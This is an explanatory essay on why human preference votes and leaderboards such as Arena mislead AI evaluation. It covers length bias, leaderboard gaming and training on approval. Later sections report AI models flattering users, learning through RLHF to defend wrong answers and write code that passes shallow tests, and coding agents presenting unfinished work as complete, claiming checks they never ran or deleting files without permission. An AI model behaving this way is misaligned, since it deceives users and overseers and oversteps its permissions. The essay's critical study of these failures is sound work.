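Citations can also make an answer look more reliable than it is. Much of the evidence comes from *arenas*, public websites where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. Over seven weeks, *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes on models that search the web. It added terms to the Bradley–Terry model for differences between the two answers, such as the number of sources cited, and found that answers with more citations tended to win.

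The researchers then had a language model read the pages cited in about 800 conversations and judge whether they supported the claims. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. If these are log odds, as is usual in this model, a one-unit advantage in either kind of citation on the researchers' normalized scale would raise a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

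Visitors apparently gave an irrelevant source nearly as much credit as a relevant one. These are only correlations, and answers with many citations may also be better in other ways. Researchers could control for this by showing raters the same text with different citations. In an ordinary ranking study, they can check the citations and mark the unsupported ones before anyone votes.

### Length and formatting

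Length had an even larger coefficient in *Search Arena*, at 0.334, but the coefficient was only 0.156 for simple factual questions. Miroyan and colleagues describe the overall result as a bias towards wordy answers, but the difference suggests that visitors partly adjust to how much detail a question needs.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *JudgmentBench* because they varied the length of the documents. They had Claude Opus 4.6 produce legal work at three levels of quality by asking for excellent, good or intermediate analysis, precision and judgment. In 1,530 comparisons, practising lawyers chose the higher-level document 66.9% of the time. But that document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so always choosing the longer document would have picked the higher-level one far more often than the lawyers did.

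Twelve of the lawyers later rejudged 300 of their pairs, after the researchers had regenerated the weaker document in each to roughly reverse the length gap. If the excellent document had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,400, the new version had about 2,600. The lawyers' preference for the excellent documents fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The 95% interval for the drop is wide, at 11 to 41 points.

A simple model splits the original preference into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q:

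before = 50 + Q + L,

after = 50 + Q − L.

The two results give L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. At equal length, lawyers would choose the excellent document about 57% of the time, so length accounted for roughly two thirds of its original lead over an even split. The model assumes that regenerating the weaker document changed nothing that mattered except its length. The extra pages may have contained useful analysis, in which case the lawyers were partly rewarding substance.

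If length is not part of the quality under study, researchers should ask every system for the same length and report the average length of each system's outputs. They can also correct for length statistically after the vote, but this may remove real differences in quality.

How strongly raters prefer longer answers may also depend on whether they read or hear them. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared 94 people's ratings of the same answers as text and as speech. Longer answers got higher ratings in both, but the effect was about 40% larger for text, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Developers of voice assistants should therefore have raters listen to answers instead of reading them.

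The effects of formatting and length are hard to separate because long answers tend to contain more lists and bold text. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) tried to separate them using votes from compar:IA, the French government's arena, by including formatting, length and language in one statistical model. Many of the effects still overlapped. Bold text and varied vocabulary had the most stable association with votes.

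It is unclear whether a preference for formatted text is a bias, since bold text can help a reader find the answer. But *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the arena, warns that some visitors may not read both answers carefully and may rely on length, tone or formatting instead. Researchers who want to compare content can remove the formatting from all the answers. If the formatting is part of the product, they should leave it in and ask raters about it separately.

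### Agreement with the user

People also tend to like AI models that agree with them. Researchers call a model *sycophantic* if it flatters users or supports their views when an honest answer would not. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher in two experiments, one with hypothetical situations and one with live conversations. It also reports that such answers can harm people's judgment.

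In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI. When the researchers asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. These participants often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Asking which AI gave the most useful advice might therefore have produced a different winner.

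Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed one to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and gave the fourth no special instructions. In a benchmark where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the uninstructed version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

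The researchers then had 398 people use one version each, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails. Participants rated the accurate version as significantly less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the uninstructed one. They seem to have disliked disagreement more than they enjoyed extra flattery, although the uninstructed version was already fairly agreeable.

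Researchers can reduce this problem by having someone with no stake in the question judge the answer, but only the person who wrote a request knows exactly what they wanted. When experts reviewed 100 votes from *Search Arena*, they agreed with the original user 68% of the time, excluding ties. A good compromise is to ask users whether the answer addressed their request and independent experts whether it was right.

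### Qualities that a comparison hides

A ranking puts one output first even when none is usable. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 comparisons of medical answers from more than 700 clinicians. The clinicians also scored the answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, where −1 or below meant a clinically meaningful failure. Of 1,226 answers to questions about electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), 89.9% failed on accuracy or harmlessness. A ranking alone would still have put one model first, without showing how often the answers failed. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, are now well out of date.

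A yes-or-no question such as "Would you use this as it is?" would easily show whether raters find their first choice usable. Suppose HARMONY's volunteers had accepted only 30% of its first-place reconstructions. Its first-place share would still be 67.0%, but its room would have been both ranked first and accepted in only about 20% of judgments.

A ranking also gives narrow and decisive wins the same weight. If raters find A slightly better in 60 comparisons and B much better in 40, A wins 60% to 40%, although many users might reasonably choose B. Researchers can ask raters how large the difference is, but the answers may be unreliable when the difference is small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants could call one answer "slightly better" or "much better" than another. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. The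 "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test models.

Raters cannot judge **variety** when they see one output per system for each item. An image generator could draw nearly the same face for every request for "a doctor" and still win each comparison. A system can even lose comparisons because its outputs are more varied. Suppose 60% of raters prefer warm lighting to cool lighting in portraits, and two systems differ only in that A always uses warm lighting while B alternates between the two. A wins half of the comparisons in which both portraits are warm and 60% of those in which B's is cool, or 55% overall.

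Yang and colleagues generated 50 versions of each legal document and gave different lawyers different versions, so that a single lucky output could not decide the result. But each lawyer still saw only one version at each level of quality. To measure variety, researchers need to show several outputs for the same request, such as a grid of nine pictures from each system, and ask which set is more varied. They should ask about quality separately, because a system can produce variety by making mistakes.

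Rare failures may not appear in the sample. If a system fails badly on 1% of rooms, a random sample of 20 rooms has only an 18% chance of including one. Collecting 300 rankings of the same 20 rooms doesn't change this. Even if raters saw no failures in 20 randomly chosen rooms, the true failure rate could be as high as about 14%. With 300 rooms and no failures, the limit would be about 1%.

Failures that do appear may hardly affect the first-place share. If a system wins 70% of ordinary items but produces something dangerous on 2% of all items and loses those, its share falls only to 68.6%. This 1.4-point drop is smaller than the margin of error in nearly every study described so far.

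The clinicians' results show that a preference ranking can miss large differences in risk. Clinicians preferred GPT-OSS 120B most, narrowly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models' Bradley–Terry scores imply that clinicians would choose GPT-OSS in about 52% of direct comparisons between the two. But 18.0% of GPT-OSS's harmlessness scores were failures, compared with 7.2% of Gemini's.

Different models answered different questions, so the results don't prove that GPT-OSS is more dangerous. Across the twelve models in the published table, rankings by preference and by harmlessness failures are almost unrelated, with a Spearman's rho of about 0.06. The seven models that didn't interpret heart recordings show no clear relationship either.

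Preferences and safety scores conflicted less often in individual comparisons. Clinicians preferred an answer they had scored as less harmless in only 4.0% of cases. But in another 42.0%, they gave both answers the same harmlessness score, so something else must have decided the vote. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted votes about as well as accuracy and harmlessness did. Elhassan and colleagues describe the first three as surface features, which seems too dismissive of completeness, since an answer that leaves out a warning may be unsafe.

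Researchers should look for serious failures deliberately and report their number separately. In *Human Evaluation*, a lecture on testing software that writes text, Reiter recommends adding difficult cases to the sample. He also warns that there can be hundreds or thousands of unusual cases, too many for any study to cover. A study that finds no failures can therefore put an upper limit on the failure rate for the kinds of cases it sampled, but it can't show that a system is safe.

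Raters cannot detect some common mistakes without extra information. In one of Reiter's examples, a computer-generated basketball report said that the Memphis Grizzlies had a strong first half and outscored the Phoenix Suns 59–42. The Grizzlies were actually behind, 46–52. The sentence reads well, and a rater without the match statistics would have no reason to doubt it.

For such texts, Reiter prefers to have people mark each error and its type. He used crowdworkers who knew basketball, had three of them check every report, and counted an error if most of them agreed. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) recommends splitting a text into single facts and checking them one at a time. In the basketball report, the final score would be one fact and the half-time score another. A fluent sentence is less likely to distract a checker who only has to compare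 two numbers.

In a sample of 19 papers from leading medical journals, Elangovan and colleagues found nine that measured factual correctness or completeness with opinion scales instead of checking individual facts. Checking individual facts, however, can't show whether the whole text is coherent. For HARMONY, the equivalent check would be to list the objects in each room and have a checker mark whether each one is present and in the right place.

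### Usefulness after the study

People can prefer a tool that makes them slower and more prone to mistakes. Elangovan and colleagues cite an older experiment in which participants sorted categories using a one-level menu and a two-level menu. The participants preferred the two-level menu, although they worked much faster and made fewer mistakes with the one-level menu.

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar gap in programming. They gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to solve as many coding tasks as they could. A control group worked without AI, and everyone else had one of several AI assistants, which either suggested code as the person typed or answered questions in a chat window. The researchers measured how long people took and how often they accepted suggestions or copied code from the chat.

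| Model | Change in time per task, compared with no AI | Suggestions accepted (%) | Chat answers with copied code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds slower | 9 | 29 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds faster | 5 | 27 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds faster | 15 | 35 |

The first column combines both kinds of assistant. Programmers were faster with CodeLlama-34b than with the smaller CodeLlama-7b, but accepted fewer of its suggestions and copied slightly less code. They also rated its suggestions less helpful, at 3.3 out of 10 compared with 4.2. Both models are obsolete, but the same mismatch between speed and preference could easily occur with newer ones.

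The differences in acceptance and copying between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance, so the evidence that people preferred the less helpful model is weaker than the table suggests. There is better evidence that preferences missed a real benefit. In the chat window, people finished tasks 22.8% faster with the larger model (95% interval 2.8% to 38.7%) but showed no sign of preferring its code. This may be partly because it took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the others, which annoyed some users but didn't significantly affect their performance.

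Participants also rated chat assistants as much more helpful than autocomplete suggestions, although the groups using each performed similarly. People's later actions were more informative than their first reactions. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code up to a minute later. Suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the time savings.

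More recently, in the email part of their study, Naveed and Fain compared how much people liked a model's feedback with how good their revised emails were. People wrote a draft, got feedback from one version of the model and revised the email themselves. A model judge then scored the final emails with no information about which version had given the feedback. Scores didn't differ significantly between versions, although people had liked the accurate version less. With only about 50 people per version and two short emails each, the study could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

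Researchers can measure usefulness directly by having people do a task with each system's output. Reiter describes software that summarizes conversations between doctors and patients. A ranking could show which summary doctors liked best, but not how much time it saved them. Once the software was in use, researchers found that doctors spent on average 9% less time correcting its summaries than they had previously spent writing their own, and the records had slightly fewer errors.

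An earlier project sent smokers either a personalized letter, a standard letter or a short note of thanks. Six months later it asked them whether they had stopped smoking, using saliva samples to confirm the answers. The standard letter worked at least as well as the personalized one, a result that asking people which letter they preferred could not have shown.

Such tests take more time, and their results also depend on the software's interface and the users' training. It makes sense to use a ranking study to narrow a long list to two or three systems, then test those on a real task. For the motion-capture systems described earlier, researchers could time professional animators as they correct each system's clips. For HARMONY, they could time designers as they rearrange the furniture in each reconstruction.

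### Groups with opposite preferences

An overall share can be an accurate average and still hide opposite preferences in different groups of raters. Suppose 70% of one group prefers system A to system B, but only 30% of a second, equally large group does. A's overall share is 50%, the same as we would expect if no rater had a preference.

The result of a ranking study also depends on whom the researchers recruit. Suppose 70% of one group prefers system A to system B, but only 30% of a second group does. If 80% of the raters come from the first group and the rest from the second, A wins with 62%. If 80% of the eventual users come from the second group and the rest from the first, only 38% of users will prefer A. The researchers would then choose the wrong system even if they measured every rater's preference perfectly.

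People may disagree because they want different things. In the study with three AIs, most participants chose the sycophantic one, but 45.4% chose one of the others. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely than those who chose the sycophantic one to say that it gave the most objective advice.

Location and profession could matter in the same way. A clinician may reject a treatment that is standard elsewhere because local hospitals can't provide it. Elhassan and colleagues, whose clinicians worked in more than 28 countries, note that an average could hide differences due to regional practice and the mix of raters. Their failure rates varied widely by specialty, from 3.6% in reproductive health to 38.2% in pathology, even among the specialties with more than 1,000 answers that didn't involve heart recordings. These figures reflect the difficulty of the questions as well as the raters.

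Researchers should decide in advance which groups matter. If they know the makeup of the eventual audience, they can weight the groups' shares to match it.

Measuring each group's share separately takes more raters than most studies have. If HARMONY's 300 rankings came from two equal groups, and the design effect were 2.9 as assumed earlier, each group's share would have a margin of error of about 13 points. The gap between the groups would have a margin of about 18 points, so the study would detect only very large differences. A study with 100 people per group and one independent judgment each would easily detect a gap between 70% and 30%, because the margin for that gap would be about 13 points.

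### When preference is the right measure

Preference remains a reasonable measure of taste. If 70% of listeners prefer one synthetic voice for an audiobook, no separate fact could prove them wrong. Naturalness and artistic style are similar because they depend largely on how people perceive the output. Researchers still need suitable raters and a clear question, but they don't need an independent set of correct answers.

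Researchers can also measure realism by showing people an image briefly and asking whether it is real or generated, as in the studies Bylinskii and colleagues describe. If people need less time to recognize one system's images as fake than another's, the first system's images are less convincing. This test has correct answers, so it doesn't depend on whether people like the images, but it doesn't reveal how people recognized the fakes.

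Comparisons can also capture aspects of quality that a list of criteria misses. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* scored some documents with detailed checklists written by legal experts. Their checklist scores ranked the document from the higher quality level first 54.2% of the time, compared with 66.9% for direct comparisons. The checklists often failed to separate documents from different levels, which got the same score on about three quarters of the individual criteria. Checklist evaluations also took longer, with a median of 4.7 minutes instead of 1.9.

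The comparisons may have done better partly because the lawyers preferred longer documents, and different checklists might have worked better. But the result is a good reason to keep the overall comparison and add separate criteria to it. The comparison shows which document experienced lawyers would choose, and the checklist can show whether a document contains a particular mistake.

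## What happens when developers optimise for votes

Researchers usually run a ranking study once, after finishing their system. A public leaderboard collects votes continuously, so developers can see what wins, change their models and enter them again. A developer who keeps whichever version gets more votes will gradually select for everything voters reward, including length, confidence and flattery, without intending to.

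### How the voting site works

The best-known leaderboard is run by Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Visitors choose between two unnamed models' answers or declare a tie, and the site ranks the models by their Bradley–Terry strengths. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major AI laboratory uses the leaderboard and that Arena's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualized revenue.

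Arena shows the strengths as ratings on a scale like the one used in chess:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400)),

where the gap is A's rating minus B's.

| Rating gap | Expected win rate for the higher-rated model (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4 |
| 50 | 57.1 |
| 100 | 64.0 |
| 200 | 76.0 |
| 400 | 90.9 |

On this scale, HARMONY's lead over SAM3D would be about 290 points. Chatbot Arena fixed its scale by giving one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, a rating of 1,114 (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*). A tie counts as half a win for each side, so a model can have a 64% win rate even if voters choose it outright less often than that.

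Unlike the raters in a designed study, Arena's visitors choose whether to take part and what to ask. This gives the site far more judgments than any laboratory could pay for, on real requests. But nobody knows how well the visitors represent the users a developer cares about, and the mix of requests can change which model wins even if the models stay the same. Suppose A beats B on 60% of coding requests and 45% of all others. If coding makes up 30% of the requests, A wins 49.5% overall. If it makes up 40%, A wins 51%.

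Each request also normally gets only one vote, from the person who wrote it, so researchers can't calculate inter-rater agreement or tell a careless vote from an unusual taste. Millions of votes make the interval around a rating very narrow, but they don't correct for bias in who voted. Some voters may also try to make a particular model win. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred planted votes changed the top of the ranking, and other work showing that attackers can recognize a model from its answers.

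### Correcting for style

In August 2024, the organizers introduced *style control* to reduce the advantage of long, heavily formatted answers. They added terms to the Bradley–Terry model for how the two answers differ in length and in their use of headings, lists and bold text. In simplified form,

ln(odds that A wins) = strength of A − strength of B + b × (difference in style),

with the strengths on a logarithmic scale. The software estimates b and all the strengths together. It can separate a model's strength from its wordiness because the same model writes longer answers to some requests than to others. Suppose two models win equally often when their answers are the same length, but A usually writes more and wins 57% of all votes. A's ordinary rating would be about 50 points higher, and style control would shrink the gap to roughly zero.

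In the first results, length had a much larger effect than formatting. Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B moved up. All four models are now obsolete, but the changes were large enough to matter to anyone choosing from the list.

Style control can remove only the effects of features that the software counts. The effects of a confident tone, flattery and irrelevant citations stay in the rating unless someone adds a term for them. Style control can also remove too much. If an answer is longer because it includes a necessary warning, the regression may attribute some of the votes earned by the warning to length.

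Arena now argues that rewarding style isn't wrong in itself, since good formatting and prose help people understand an answer. It worries more that a stylish answer will hide errors. Style control doesn't address that directly, because it doesn't measure whether an answer is correct.

### Publishing the best of many variants

Before releasing a model, a developer can enter several versions on the site under false names and see how each one does. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found 27 private variants from Meta in a single month before it released Llama 4. The site did not require developers to publish every score, and few developers knew they could test so many versions.

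This can inflate a score even if all the variants are equally good. Each variant's measured rating differs from its true one by chance, and the developer picks the luckiest. In a close contest, one percentage point of win rate is worth about 7 rating points. A variant with 1,000 independent votes has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, or about 11 rating points. On average, the best of several equal variants will exceed its true rating by

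inflation = standard error × c,

where c is the average maximum of that many random draws from a standard normal curve. It is 0.85 for three variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27.

| Equal variants tested | Average inflation with 1,000 votes each (points) | Average inflation with 3,000 votes each (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |

With 27 equal variants, there is also about a 50% chance that at least one will have a 95% interval entirely above its true rating. A 22-point inflation corresponds to only about three percentage points of win rate, but it can move a variant past several close rivals.

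In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. At the vote counts in the table, luck alone would produce a much smaller gain, so most of a 100-point gain would have to come from real differences between the variants.

In their reply, the site's organizers disputed some of the paper's figures and said that any developer could test variants. They also said that they publish a score only for the model a developer releases. That policy stops developers from advertising the score of a version nobody else can use, but it doesn't remove the inflation if the votes that picked the winner still count towards its rating. The simplest remedy is to discard those votes and rate the released model on new ones. Even if the site keeps them, an inflation of 22 points after the first 1,000 votes would shrink to about 2 points after 9,000 new votes.

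New votes don't help if the variants really differ. The developer may have picked the variant that flatters people most, and new voters from the same site will like it just as much. The rating correctly describes what Arena's visitors prefer, but it is weaker evidence that the model is more accurate or useful.

The paper's other main criticism is that developers had unequal access to data. Its analysis covers about 2 million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. By its estimate, Google received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% between them. On some days, up to 34% of comparisons included a model from OpenAI or Google, about ten times the highest rate for models from the Allen Institute for AI.

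Developers can use Arena data to train models for the kind of requests Arena gets. When the researchers raised the proportion of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from requests like those on the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The experiment didn't measure how much of this improvement carries over to other users.

The paper also found that 205 of the 243 models had disappeared from the comparisons, although the organizers listed only 47 as retired. A model that leaves early keeps a rating based on old requests and rivals, which makes it hard to compare with newer models. The paper discloses that several of its researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. It recommends permanently publishing every score, including those of private variants, and limiting each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time.

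Arena has since become more open about its calculations. It released its ranking software in December 2025 and its full leaderboard history in April 2026. Outsiders can now use these to check how the published rankings changed over time, but the history doesn't include scores that developers kept private.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised a rating that put it second on the leaderboard. The rating was for an "experimental" version that differed from the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's organizers said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of that model's comparisons, changed their policy and added the downloadable version, which entered the leaderboard in 32nd place.

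The votes for the experimental version may all have been genuine, but the rating was misleading because readers assumed it described the released model. Anyone who quotes a leaderboard position should therefore give the exact version and settings, and check that other people can use them. The same precaution applies to a small ranking study, where a laboratory might tune its system for the 20 items in the study and then release something else.

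The case also suggests how far a developer can move a model up the leaderboard by tuning it for votes. Meta may have changed other things between the two versions, so tuning may not explain the whole difference. But the fall of 30 places is much too large to be due to chance variation in the votes.

### How few votes can change first place

Huang and colleagues found that removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, from a set of Chatbot Arena data was enough to change the top model. They couldn't try every combination, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones and recalculated the ranking in full. The method may miss some fragile rankings, but the recalculation confirms each change it reports.

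Upsets are the most influential votes. If the leader has a 95% chance of beating a weak opponent under the Bradley–Terry model, a loss lowers the leader's rating about 19 times as much as a win raises it. The votes that decide first place may therefore not involve the second-placed model.

Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. If a model has 1,000 evenly split votes, removing two losses raises its rating by less than one point, so the top two models must have been practically level. A confidence interval would have shown that too. Arena has always published these intervals and the ties they imply, but companies that advertise first place tend to leave them out.

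Rankings on MT-bench, an older test with expert raters and carefully written questions, were much harder to change. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because of the raters and questions. The gaps between the models may also have mattered, since the researchers found that rankings are more fragile when the ratings are close. Replacing people with model judges made no consistent difference.

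### Training on approval

Developers also use human preferences in training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they train a reward model on people's choices, much as researchers build image scorers such as PickScore, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This training does nothing to discourage mistakes that people overlook, and it encourages those that make an answer more convincing.

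Wen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. People had a few minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered questions about a long text or solved programming problems. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people approved more of the model's answers, but it was no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The model had learned to defend wrong answers more persuasively and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to try.

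Approval can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct, and people accept 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. They then approve 56% of all answers. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that people accept 64% of them, approval rises to about 70% while accuracy stays at 40%. People comparing the two versions in a ranking study would probably favour the one with the more convincing wrong answers.

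The models in this experiment are now old, and the people worked under time pressure. With more time or better tools, they would have caught more errors. But ordinary users also check answers quickly, and as models take on harder work, fewer users can tell whether an answer is right.

The same thing happened in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its main model, and three days later began withdrawing the update because the model had become excessively agreeable. It praised bad ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

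Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison with the existing version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results. None of the tests used to decide on the release specifically measured sycophancy.

A larger comparison would probably not have helped, because the additional users would have liked the agreeable version too. The experts' impressions were more useful here, even though they came from a few people and couldn't be given a confidence interval. Researchers who get a comment like this during a study should find out what caused it before they trust a favourable share.

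Developers can also train on a leaderboard's own votes. In October 2026, Arena described training image generators on 5 million votes from its site, combined with rewards for meeting explicit criteria. The method moved one model, FLUX.2-dev, to second place on Arena's live text-to-image leaderboard. New visitors preferred its pictures, so in that sense the improvement is real. But voters with similar tastes provided both the training votes and the test votes, so a designed study with other raters would better show whether people elsewhere agree.

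### What Arena measures besides votes

In 2026, Arena began to add measures that votes tend to miss. Its factuality ranking, which it introduced in July, works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the comparisons that visitors have already voted on.
2. Split each answer into single claims and keep those that a web search can check.
3. Have AI search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true.
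4. Average the probabilities for each answer. The answer with the higher average wins, and a bigger gap counts as a stronger win.
5. Fit one set of ratings to the human votes and the factuality results together.

Arena's combined ranking gives factuality a default weight of 25% and votes 75%. Visitors see the ordinary ranking unless they change the settings to show the combined one.

Arena checked more than 2 million claims and judged 87% of those in ordinary conversations to be true. Answers contained about five claims on average, or roughly 0.65 false claims each. Models that visitors liked were only slightly more likely to be factual. When Arena gave factuality more weight, OpenAI's and xAI's models generally rose or stayed level, and Anthropic's and Google's fell or stayed level. A developer with a falling score can't tell from the score alone whether its answers contain more errors than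 before, because the score also depends on competing models.

An answer that makes no checkable claims ties with a truthful opponent and beats one whose claims are mostly false. This avoids penalising a model for admitting that it doesn't know, and the human votes should keep a model from succeeding by refusing everything. However, the average counts all errors equally, so an answer with one dangerous error among ten claims scores 90%, while one with a trivial error among five scores 80%. People who need to know how harmful the errors are would still have to look at them individually.

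Arena also ranks *agents*, models that use software tools to carry out longer tasks such as writing and running code. Its agent ranking, described by Arena (2026), replaced pairwise votes with evidence from single sessions. The site assigns models to sessions at random, so no model gets easier tasks on average, and compares each model's results with those of a model picked at random. The first version, in June, used five signals:

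- whether the user marked the task as a success or a failure
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
- whether the agent fixed a mistake to the user's satisfaction after a correction
- how quickly it recovered after a command failed
- whether it tried to use a tool that didn't exist, which Arena calls *tool hallucination*.

The last two come from the software environment, so an agent can't improve them by charming the user. The others still depend on the user's reaction. Random assignment doesn't fully solve this, because a model can influence who gives feedback. Suppose two agents each complete 70 of 100 tasks, and 40 satisfied users of each click "approve". If 20 disappointed users of the first agent click "disapprove" but only five of the second's do, because the rest leave without clicking, the success rates calculated from clicks will be 67% and 89%.

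Users can also approve unfinished work. Arena found that agents sometimes left out part of a task and presented the result as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who doesn't check may well mark such a task as a success. In October, Arena published an Alignment Index for problems of this kind, based on 90,000 sessions with 27 models. Newer generations did better, but even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't. The user may not discover such failures until long after giving feedback.

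The agent rankings have changed since June. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), dated November 22, covers more than a million sessions and shows four signals: task completion, praise versus complaints, response to corrections, and reliability with commands. Tool hallucination is no longer among them. The order on task completion differs from the overall order:

| Model | Coding Index | Task completion |
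|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,487 | 1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,380 | 1,334 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,329 | 1,346 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,327 | 1,303 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,313 | 1,277 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,279 | 1,298 |

Fable 5.2 leads the index by 107 points but is 8 points behind Sonnet 5.5 on task completion, so its overall lead must come from the other signals. Someone who only needs the task done might reasonably choose Sonnet, which costs about a quarter as much per task. The scores don't come from votes between two answers, so the 107-point lead doesn't imply a 65% win rate, as it would in Arena's older ratings, which look similar.

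Combining several signals makes a ranking harder to game, though how much harder depends on the formula. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place. On a benchmark with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, a typical model had to be trained on 13 tasks if the ranking used average scores, but 22 if it used the average share of rivals beaten on each task. With average scores, a very large gain on a few tasks can make up for poor results on the rest.

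The calculation is about test questions leaking into training, but the same problem can arise with user feedback. If a leaderboard averages its signals, a model can make up for completing fewer tasks by earning a lot of praise. Publishing each signal separately, as Arena does, lets readers notice when this happens. Developers can protect themselves by keeping at least one measure, such as an expert check of finished work, out of training and the choice between variants.
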